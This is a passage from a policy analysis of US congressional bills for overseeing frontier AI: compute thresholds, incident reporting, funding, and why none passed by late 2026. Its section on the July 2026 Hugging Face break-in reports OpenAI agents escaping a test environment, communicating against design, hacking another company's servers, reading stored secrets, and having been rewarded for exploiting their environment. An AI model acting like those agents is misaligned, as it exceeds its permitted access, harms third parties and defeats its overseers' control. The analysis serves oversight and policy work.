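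| Test results | Unclear | Certificates without results | From volunteers | Developer's own test, before release | Government's tests | Government access before release | Developer's report, by release |
| Access to weights | No | No | From volunteers | Possibly, during a review | On request | – | No, but verifiers see internal systems |
| Audits | Of license applicants | Power to investigate | No | Possibly, of security | Classified outside assessments | – | Yearly, plus verifiers |
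| Incident reports | Yes, no deadline | Breaches of standards only | No | No | On request | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent | 72 hours |
| Monitoring of economic effects | Yes | – | – | No | In the plan for Congress | – | No |
| Studies of new risks for Congress | Reports on new technology | – | – | Every two years | Every year | – | – |

No proposal in the table clearly required developers to tell the government before they started training a model, since the Romney group had dropped that idea from its bill. Only that bill would have given officials regular reports about hardware.

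The proposed bodies would get most of their information around the time of a model's release, through test results, early access to the model or a published report. Release is a convenient time for a regulator to look because it happens on a specific date and is the last chance to act before outsiders can misuse the model. But officials who look only then learn little about the months when a company trains a model and uses it for its own work. A company may also never release some of its strongest models.

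Two proposals would allow oversight at an earlier stage. Under S.2938, the energy secretary could demand material from the start of a training run, if the secretary knew about the run. The FRONTIER Act's quarterly reports and verifiers would cover in-house use at large companies.

Officials can also look for dangers that no developer has reported. Under S.5616, the Romney group's office would have studied "unforeseen challenges and new risks" from advanced AI, though its first study could have arrived as late as three years after enactment. The office would also have told Congress each year how many models it had reviewed and with what outcomes, so members could have seen whether it ever refused one.

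S.2938 has a faster schedule and would require the department to give Congress a plan and update it every year. The plan would have to describe whether the tested systems can copy themselves and automate AI development, and whether they threaten labor markets. Only S.2938 and the 2023 framework, both written by Blumenthal and Hawley, plainly cover effects on the economy.

### Does 10^26 still work as a threshold?

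S.5616, S.2938 and the FRONTIER Act apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. S.5616 also set a hardware threshold of 10^20 operations per second for data centers. At full theoretical speed, a data center of that size could train a covered model in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. At a third of that speed, it would take about five weeks.

The reports would therefore have given officials a list of the sites that could train a covered model within weeks. A site half that size would not have been listed, although it could train the same model in about ten weeks at the same rate, so a developer willing to take longer could have trained a covered model without using a reportable data center.

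By 2026 a bigger problem was that some of the best models no longer needed 10^26 operations. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes the further statement that many used "considerably less." It also reports a clarification from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that the totals include the later stages of training as well as the first. Counting the computing power for fine-tuning, as the FRONTIER Act does, would therefore not bring these models back under the law.

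The statement covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest could exceed the threshold, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the same thread. Other developers may also need more computing power for the same result. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but cannot see their data.

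McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used. A regulator who relied on public estimates would therefore have believed that the law covered models it did not cover. Because laboratories usually keep these totals secret, only the developer could have corrected the mistake.

Under S.5616, the office would not have reviewed most of the 2026 Claude models, however good they were at hacking or biology. The testers under S.2938 would have missed them too. The FRONTIER Act is a little better because a company that has trained even one model above the threshold becomes a frontier developer, and large frontier developers must register and hire an auditor. But the duties on catastrophic risk concern frontier models, so they could still fail to cover a dangerous model from a smaller training run.

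The 2023 framework, the two committee bills and Warner's July 2026 bill do not depend on the number. Warner's bill defines frontier models by what they can do. That would give companies less certainty, but the tradeoff seems worthwhile given Kaplan's figures.

### Could officials have changed the definition in time?

Under S.5616, the commerce secretary could only recommend a new definition to Congress. The recommendations were due at least every two years and had to reflect how models could increase weapons and cyber risks, which is a sensible basis. But the office would have received test results only for models above 10^26 operations, so it would have had the least evidence about the models that were most important to add to the definition.

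Two years between recommendations is also too long. At MIRI's estimated rate, the computing power needed for a given capability would fall eightfold in that time. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that better algorithms reduce it about sixfold a year, or 36-fold over two years. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations at one recommendation would take fewer than 3 × 10^24 by the next.

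To address this problem, S.2938 would require the energy secretary to propose rules that "account for ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency." But here too, Congress would have to enact any new definition.

The FRONTIER Act has the quickest procedure for changing its threshold, a regulation by its under secretary. But the under secretary can only raise the threshold, and in 2026 the case was for lowering it. Removing that restriction would do more than any other small amendment to keep the bill useful.

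Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations since June 2026, according to IT之家. McCandlish said the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, and that the company thought this was reasonable. The Future of Life Institute suggested the same number in 2024 as one of several thresholds.

Cutting the compute threshold for training runs tenfold would help only temporarily. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, they would offset the cut in about 15 months, or about 27 months at MIRI's slower rate. The cut would also make hardware reports less useful as a warning, because a data center just large enough to be reported under S.5616 could finish a run of 10^25 operations in about 28 hours at full speed.

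McCandlish wanted to keep computing power as a measure, but thought regulators should also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which scores how well a model predicts text before its developer trains it to be an assistant. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would cross a limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

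Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed drawbacks, including that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. Much of a model's coding skill comes from that stage. None of the seven proposals would have required developers to report loss figures, though the energy secretary could have requested them under S.2938.

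### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

The break-in of July 2026 is a useful test because investigators have published detailed dates. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated during a cybersecurity evaluation, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. The attack began on July 11, and most of the activity stopped the next day.

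*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. OpenAI's technical report attributes much of the activity to a "highly capable, internal-only research model," though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

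OpenAI had warnings weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face, as Sabin reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026). In late May, an internal team noticed that models in testing were reaching the open internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised another alert, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue. In mid-July, Hugging Face reported the break-in, and on July 21 OpenAI said its models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

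The answers in the next table are inferences from the wording of the seven proposals, because no court or agency has applied any of them to these events. The answers assume that each proposal was in force by May 2026, with its rules written, that OpenAI's internal model was large enough to be covered, and that a reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident. OpenAI knew of the incident by July 21 at the latest.

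| Proposal | When officials would probably have known | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | After the attack, with no fixed date | A license required a program for reporting incidents |
| Thune–Klobuchar | When the news became public | The agents were not making any of the decisions the bill lists |
| Cantwell–Young | When OpenAI chose to tell them | All cooperation was voluntary |
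| Romney group, S.5616 | When the news became public | The bill had no incident reports, and there was no release to review |
| Hawley–Blumenthal, S.2938 | When the news became public, then in great detail | Developers report incidents only if the secretary asks |
| Warner | By July 24 if urgent, otherwise by August 20 | Incident reports within 72 hours or 30 days |
| FRONTIER Act | Early June at best, July 24 at worst | Developers must report a loss of control within 72 hours |

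The range for the FRONTIER Act is wide because it would require reports of a loss of control even when no harm has followed. If OpenAI had treated the discovery in late May as a loss of control, the Commerce Department would have heard about it more than five weeks before the attack. A report on the June 27 alert would have been due on June 30, eleven days before the attack. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and the employees who let the evaluation continue presumably did not think they had lost control. OpenAI could also have disclosed the escapes in its quarterly report on in-house risks, if it had considered them worth including.

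It is also unclear what the department could have done with an early report. The commerce secretary's emergency power covers in-house use, but models reaching the internet from a test environment might not have counted as an imminent catastrophic risk in June. Officials could still have called OpenAI to ask why the evaluation was running, and that alone might have led the company to stop it.

Under S.5616, the office would have had nothing to review, because OpenAI was not seeking to release the internal model. The model also did not meet the bill's definition, which requires it to be "accessible to users in the United States." The bill could have helped more with prevention, because its red-teaming standards were to cover cyber risks during development and training. The office could therefore have required developers to contain models securely during hacking tests, and OpenAI would have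 had to report on how it complied.

A review before release could even have misled officials. OpenAI turned off some safeguards for the evaluation so that the results would show what the models could really do. It reported that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Officials who examined a finished product with those guardrails on could reasonably have approved it, and would have learned nothing about the risks of testing the same model without them.

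S.2938 clearly covers the break-in, since the agents operated far beyond the scope OpenAI intended. But the secretary would have had no reason to ask about it before the news came out. OpenAI might also have argued that a model it never sold was not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce," though courts usually read that phrase broadly.

Once officials knew about the break-in, however, S.2938 would have been the best of the seven for finding its cause. According to The Decoder, METR thinks such an investigation must establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people, and whether particular runs of reinforcement learning had encouraged the behavior. Answering the last question requires training records, which the energy secretary could have demanded along with the weights. That question mattered here because OpenAI found that its training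 had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

METR had no such legal right. OpenAI invited METR's investigators in, gave them more than a thousand transcripts, and could redact non-public information before they published. METR reported that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. That is a good result for a voluntary arrangement, but it depended on OpenAI wanting the investigation.

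The assumption about the size of the internal model may be wrong. California said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's law on frontier models, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 operations alone had left the incident outside the rules, but could not see OpenAI's training data, so this is weak evidence about the model's size. If the model used fewer than 10^26 operations, neither S.2938 nor the FRONTIER Act would have covered it, and the Commerce and Energy departments would both have learned of the attack from the news. Warner's July bill, which uses a definition based on capability, would probably still have covered the model.

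In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen a statute it once opposed.

The European Union's AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents, but the scope of that requirement is also unclear. Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the break-in was reportable but that future ones might not be. Constantin thought the rules might not cover the internal model that carried out most of the break-in. Congress could avoid this argument by explicitly requiring developers to report incidents involving models they use only in-house.

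### Staff and money

CAISI is the closest thing the government has to any of these bodies, and Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. METR's investigation of one incident at OpenAI suggests how far that money would go. Two METR employees and a contractor from another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 worth of AI model access, which they received free. Paying for that access would take 4 percent of CAISI's maximum funding for the year, before any salaries.

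The investigators still could not read all of the more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. A government team would face the same volume. It would also have to pay for its computing or accept it free from the company under investigation, which would look bad even if it did no harm.

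If each of the 50 special hires under S.5616 cost $300,000 a year in pay and overhead, together they would cost $15 million a year and use up the bill's $50 million in a little over three years, leaving nothing for computing or ordinary staff. Spread over five years, the $50 million would have come to $10 million a year, equal to CAISI's current budget.

The office would also have had a heavy workload. If developers had sent it 30 notices a year and it had reviewed each for the full 90 days, about seven reviews would have been under way at any time (30 × 90 ÷ 365), with roughly seven special hires for each. Those hires would also have had to write the standards, update the tests and handle second reviews. Seven specialists might have managed a review that only involved reading a developer's results, but they could not have repeated many of the tests.

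S.2938 would have the government do the testing itself, which costs much more, but would provide no new money. Manchin and Murkowski's 2024 bill for the same department would have authorized $2.4 billion a year, about 240 times CAISI's appropriation, though mostly for research.

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would face companies that spend far more than CAISI does. The act defines a large developer as one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months, or about $333 million a year. CAISI's whole budget is about 3 percent of that yearly amount, and about 0.3 percent of the yearly spending of the smallest company that could count as very large.

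The bill addresses part of this mismatch by making developers pay for their own auditors and verifiers. A verifier charging $20 million a year, twice CAISI's budget, would cost the smallest very large developer about 0.6 percent of its AI spending. Private verifiers could also pay salaries close to the industry's, which a government office usually cannot, and the government would get reports from people with real access.

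But someone in the Commerce Department would have to understand those reports, compare the verifiers' judgments and notice when a developer had left something out. The bill provides no money for this work. Obernolte's separate bill would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI, which is only as much as one verifier's fee in this example.

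## Why none of the proposals became law

In recent Congresses, about 2 percent of bills became law under their own number. Between 2023 and 2026, members introduced at least nine bills that would have set up, made permanent or empowered a federal overseer of AI. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of becoming law, the chance of all nine failing would be 0.98^9, or about 83 percent. This estimate is crude because Congress often folds small bills into larger ones and because bills with powerful sponsors do better than average. But Schumer and Thune each sponsored one of these bills and each controlled the Senate floor for part of that time, so their support should have helped more than it did.

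### Late starts and lost months

Timing almost completely explains some of the failures. Romney introduced S.5616 with 15 days of the Congress left, and the two Commerce Committee bills reached the Senate calendar a day earlier, too late for the year-end legislation of 2024. The FRONTIER Act and Warner's bills came in the second half of 2026, shortly before an election. In September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to postpone the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act before it left for six weeks. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), by September 28 the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on household electricity costs.

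Other bills had plenty of time. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S.2938 with about 15 months of the Congress left, and it appears never to have had a hearing. The Thune–Klobuchar bill had more than 13 months left but waited over eight months for a markup.

Some of the delay was deliberate. In May 2023 Blumenthal urged Congress to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real." That same week Heinrich, who would soon help run Schumer's forums, warned that moving fast was also risky and that people needed time to understand the technology, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers suggest agency to supervise artificial intelligence* (2023). His caution was reasonable, since the witnesses that month could not agree on what a regulator should measure. But the working group took a year to publish its roadmap, which left the committees less than eight months to pass anything.

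### Committee chairs and floor leaders

In September 2023 the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Reacts to Senate Artificial Intelligence Forum* described the committee as the one that "will oversee legislation affecting the AI industry." The parliamentarian referred nearly every later Senate bill on frontier models to it, including S.2938. The committee's chair could therefore stop most proposals by taking no action on them. This explanation fits S.2938 best, since neither of its sponsors sat on the committee.

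A lack of support from the Senate majority leader or the Commerce Committee chair does not explain why every bill failed. In 2024, Commerce Chair Cantwell and Majority Leader Schumer both sponsored the Cantwell–Young bill. In 2026, Commerce Chair Cruz and Majority Leader Thune were writing a bill with Klobuchar. Neither effort led to a vote of the full Senate.

Even with Majority Leader Thune as a sponsor, AI legislation was not a priority for Senate Republicans. On September 15, 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, they did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch, several of them told Roll Call. Thune told reporters that he thought his bill with Klobuchar was the right approach, but wondered whether it would get "any traction" with everything else going on. He could set aside floor time for the bill, but he had not yet decided that the subject was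 worth it, and he had no agreed text to bring up.

### Who would test, and who could block

Congress did not agree on a text in large part because members disagreed about who should hold power over the companies. Touchberry (2026) found in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that Democrats generally wanted heavier rules than Republicans, but that members disagreed widely even within their own parties.

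Members of Congress disagreed deeply, even over who should control an AI "kill switch". Everett and Gold reported in September 2026 that Kennedy's bill would require AI companies to build a switch and control it themselves. He planned to ask for unanimous consent because he thought nothing else was achievable soon. A House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would also require a switch, but it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, wanted the industry to work out its own rules first and Congress to write some of them into law afterwards.

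This dispute explains the stalled talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar better than anything else does.

Opposition to strong federal powers explains the failures of 2024 poorly. The Cantwell–Young bill left testing voluntary and gave no official the power to block a model, which gave opponents little to object to, but it still never reached the floor. The Thune–Klobuchar bill, which also failed, let companies certify themselves.

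Weaker bills got further. Committees approved three of the nine bills, those two in July 2024 and Obernolte's bill for CAISI in June 2026. None of the three would have let the government hold back a frontier model because it was dangerous, so a senator could vote for a measurement office without settling who should be able to stop a product launch. S.5616, Warner's bill and the FRONTIER Act would each have given officials more power, and none appears to have had a markup.

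### Lobbying, campaign money and the developers' appeals

OpenAI and Anthropic quickly expanded their lobbying in Washington. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's total rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, reported more than $24 million in 2024, though that covered all of its federal lobbying, not just AI. Disclosure forms list the subjects and bills that lobbyists worked on, but not how much the company spent on each or which side it took.

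The campaign money came later and was much larger. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees that can raise unlimited sums and that supports light national rules in place of state laws. The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year, more than twelve times the maximum Congress gave CAISI for fiscal 2026. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favor AI safeguards.

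Leading the Future did not exist when the bills of 2023 and 2024 expired, which weakens the case that this money stopped them. The group may have made some members more cautious in 2026, but disclosure forms do not show this, and AI companies were funding both sides by then.

California is a better example of industry influence. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that frontier safety was a job for the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In Congress, no bill to control frontier models got far enough for companies to need an open campaign against it.

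Developers that publish model weights objected more specifically that they might be held responsible for what others do with copies they cannot recall. S.5616 exposed them to this because its office could block a release and the bill also covered anyone who fine-tuned a large model. The FRONTIER Act's financial thresholds spare small firms the most expensive duties, but it progressed no faster than the others before the election.

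The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 drew criticism from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Industry complained mainly about audits, while safety groups thought the draft did too little. Changing the draft to satisfy one side would have lost the sponsors support from the other.

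By the fall of 2026, some of the biggest developers were asking for binding rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed requiring risk assessments and outside testing, and giving the government power to block risky training. He also wanted developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

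These appeals did not lead to a law, which suggests that company opposition was not the main obstacle. One reason they failed is that asking for regulation commits a company to much less than endorsing a particular bill, which OpenAI declined to do when Roll Call asked about S.2938. Another is that opponents were suspicious of the companies' support. In a post that Solender cites, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

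Sacks's objection has some merit, for the same reasons that critics of licensing gave in 2023. But the waiting period would most burden the few companies able to build a much stronger model, including Anthropic. The objection is strongest against rules so expensive that no new company could ever reach the frontier. That is a reason to look closely at the thresholds, but a weak argument against having any law.

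### Executive measures instead of a statute

Presidents of both parties gave Congress reasons to wait. Under Biden, the largest developers were already reporting their training plans and test results, and the AI Safety Institute was signing agreements with developers, so senators could assume that some oversight was already in place. After the 2024 election, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, Cruz became chair of the Commerce Committee, and Romney retired.

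Trump's revocation should have strengthened the argument for a statute, because it showed that a president could end a reporting system with one signature, but a statute would have needed his signature too. In September 2026 he called warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," Roll Call reported. He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies." Johnson said of the companies that "they can self-police, they can self-regulate." None of the main bills contained a moratorium on development, but he warned that the country would lose its edge over China under one.

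Trump had some grounds for saying the government already had power over frontier AI. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed off the market until July 1. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as de facto licensing.

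The federal government had thus stopped a frontier model for 19 days although none of the bills had become law. S.5616 and the FRONTIER Act each set out how a company could contest a decision, whereas export-control decisions are largely exempt from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its testing framework. Companies that dislike regulation may therefore come to prefer a statute.

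The White House accord of September 29, 2026 was voluntary, so a company could abandon it without breaking the law. It came on the same day that Cruz blocked Warner's bill on the Senate floor. The accord was a convenient alternative for members who were reluctant to legislate, and it required no floor time.

The use of executive action in place of legislation explains the lack of urgency in 2024 and the position of Republican leaders in 2026. It does not explain the sponsors' behavior, since members introduced more oversight bills in 2026, when executive action was most forceful, than in any earlier year. A likely presidential veto is the harder obstacle, but it applied only from January 2025.

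### Preemption as the price of a deal

From 2025 on, the most common proposed deal was federal rules in exchange for limits on state ones. Companies wanted one set of rules instead of fifty. In theory the deal could give each side what it most wanted, but the sides kept disagreeing about what each should give up.

Republicans first tried to preempt state AI laws without offering federal oversight in return. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Cruz wrote a Senate version that tied the ban to federal broadband money, partly so it could pass under budget rules that require only a simple majority. He negotiated a shorter ban with Blackburn, who worried about her state's protections for musicians and about children's safety, but she abandoned the deal. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.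 Cruz voted with the majority, and only Tillis voted to keep the ban.

The 99 senators agreed less than the size of the vote suggests. Some objected to overriding states at all, some wanted a federal standard first, and others joined once the outcome was clear. The vote showed that the Senate would not accept preemption without federal rules to replace the state laws it removed. It was not a vote on federal oversight, which many of the 99 would have opposed.

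Cruz was still interested in a moratorium but had announced no plan for passing one, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). In November 2025, Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws, Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). They hoped to add it to the annual defense bill, but the final bill did not include it.

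Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. In it, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband funding. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal framework for Congress that would override state rules, with exceptions such as child safety. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed a state frontier AI law about a week later.

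The June 2026 draft was an attempt at a trade. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a package that would also write existing federal AI programs into law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would still have overridden state laws on AI development. By September this had made it unpopular with some safety advocates and some Democrats, although the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing.

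Their concern makes sense given the timing. The bill's licensed verifiers might issue their first reports about two years after enactment. If the states lost their authority on the day of enactment and got it back three years later, about two of those three years would pass before any verifier had reported on a company. Incident reports and annual audits could begin sooner and partly fill the gap. Delaying preemption until the verifiers were at work would remove most of the objection, but also much of what the companies were being offered.

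The 20 organizations that wrote to Thune and Schumer on September 16 rejected the trade. In their letter, published by ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), they asked Congress for minimum federal standards that states could strengthen, and warned against giving up strong state laws for "weaker federal standards." The signatories included Common Cause, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Cantwell was more open to a deal because she opposed preemption only if the federal standard was too weak.

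Preemption of state laws has also become a larger concession over time. No state had enacted a law on frontier models when the 2024 bills expired, so preemption had little to do with their failure. California and New York both passed one in 2025. Each new state law makes a single national standard more valuable to the companies and gives safety groups more to lose by agreeing to one. Preemption also explains little about why S.2938 stalled, because its sponsors were not offering to trade away state laws.

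### The break-ins as a test of the disaster theory

Congress now rarely passes major bipartisan laws except after a crisis. Solender pointed to the Congress that followed the Covid pandemic and the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. It passed a $1.2 trillion infrastructure law, a $280 billion law on semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades. AI had produced no comparable crisis until 2026, so the Romney group had to rely on the example of a writer who tricked a chatbot into explaining a dirty bomb.

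In the summer of 2026, agents built by a leading American company broke into another company's servers with no human directing the attack. These incidents were the first serious test of whether members of Congress had only been waiting for proof of the danger. If they had, committees should have begun acting on the proposals.

In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI in September but had no quick path to a law. Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote, Warner forced Cruz to object in public, and Cantwell moved from supporting voluntary testing to supporting mandatory standards. Yet no oversight bill appears to have cleared a committee between the break-in and the election. The three earlier committee approvals all came before the break-in. Republican leaders barely changed their position.

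Defenders of the disaster theory can reply that the break-in was the wrong kind of disaster to make Congress act. Nobody died, the public lost no service it depended on, and most voters had probably never heard of Hugging Face. An epidemic that someone caused with a model's help would put far more pressure on Congress than the theft of code repositories did.

They can also reply that five months is too short a test. Congress took almost eight months to pass accounting reform after Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. The bill was stalled until a second company, WorldCom, admitted to a huge fraud in June 2002, and the Senate then passed its version 97–0 within three weeks. After Lehman Brothers collapsed, Congress took 22 months to pass its main banking reform. By these standards, an AI law passed in 2027 would not be unusually late.

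But in both examples the president was prepared to sign. Trump kept calling the danger a hoax after the break-in, so the incident did not remove his opposition, the main obstacle in 2026. A disaster also does not create agreement on who should test the models. The accounting reform answered a similar question by creating an independent board to inspect auditors. The Senate had a bill ready by the time WorldCom collapsed, whereas the leading Senate negotiators on AI had no text to introduce in September 2026.

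### After the November 2026 election

Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* that Democrats won both chambers on November 3. The new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) wrote in a November 19 letter that Democrats could hold up to 56 Senate seats, including wins in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas.

Even with 56 Senate seats, Democrats would be four votes short of ending debate. Five Republicans whose seats were not on the 2026 ballot (Thune, Young, Moran, Hawley and Murkowski) have sponsored bills on AI risk, but they sponsored five different bills, ranging from voluntary testing to a power to block a release, so four of them might not support the same one. Overriding a veto would take 67 Senate votes, including 11 Republicans, and a two-thirds majority in the House.

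Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that because any law must survive a veto, the new majority has to aim for light rules that deal with the main concerns without holding back innovation. That may be true of a separate bill, but Democrats could also attach stronger rules to spending or defense legislation that Trump needs, so that he couldn't veto the rules without vetoing the rest.

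Committee chairs will change by formal vote in January. By custom the senior member of the majority party takes the chair, which puts Cantwell in line to run the Commerce Committee again. She would be the first chair since these proposals began to have publicly asked for mandatory federal standards on frontier models, which she did in her October framework. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, and Durbin's retirement leaves the top Democratic place on Judiciary open. Cruz will lose the power to keep a bill off the Commerce Committee's agenda, though he can still object on the floor. In the House, Johnson will lose his majority and his control of the schedule.

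It was less clear who would lead Senate Democrats. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer for the job and made AI a main theme of his campaign. At a press conference on November 19, he complained that the Senate "moves like a glacier" and promised to change procedures that let bills stall when powerful companies oppose them, according to *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026). He wants leading AI companies to undergo compulsory independent evaluation and to be liable for the harm their products cause. Changing the Senate's rules could lower the 60-vote barrier, but it would not affect the president's veto.

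Democrats also disagreed about whether AI needs its own committee. In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). According to his office, Ruben Gallego of Arizona also wanted a select committee, to cover issues including national security, jobs, children's safety and elections. Hickenlooper proposed one in November. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) presented the idea as part of a debate among Senate Democrats over how to set up guardrails quickly. Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of both chambers, with existing committees doing more oversight. In the House, Lieu had privately suggested a select committee to Democratic leaders before the election.

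A select committee would address the jurisdiction problem that Schumer's group left unsolved in 2024. It could hire technical staff and hold hearings on whole models rather than only on their uses in banking or medicine. But most select committees cannot report bills to the floor. Hickenlooper wrote that his would "complement" the others, so Commerce would presumably keep the legislation. A new panel could also take months to organize. If it got power over bills, it would take that power from Cantwell just as she became able to use it. A small staff shared by the existing committees would give the Senate much of the same expertise without a fight over jurisdiction.

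After the election, Democrats still disagreed over testing. Hickenlooper asked for a strong system of outside evaluators, Warner's bill relies on a federal board, and Cantwell wants both. Hickenlooper also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, which goes further than any of the bills. He was one of the four original sponsors of the 2024 voluntary testing bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill*. By December 4, 2026, when the Associated Press published *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms*, Democrats were presenting AI as a priority for the new Congress.

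A few weeks of the 119th Congress remained. The most plausible bill to carry a frontier AI measure was the fiscal 2027 defense authorization, which had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke 2026). Negotiators normally add outside measures to that bill only if the leaders of the relevant committees agree. Cruz and Cantwell would therefore have had to agree on a frontier AI measure, but they disagreed about both testing and preemption.

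Republicans also had a reason to hurry, since they could expect better terms on preemption while they still held both chambers. Democrats had a reason to wait, since they could expect to write the bill themselves in January, although they would still face the same president. In late September, Everett and Gold quoted Cruz as hoping for a markup in the closing weeks, but Kennedy had already guessed that an AI bill would probably be impossible then too.
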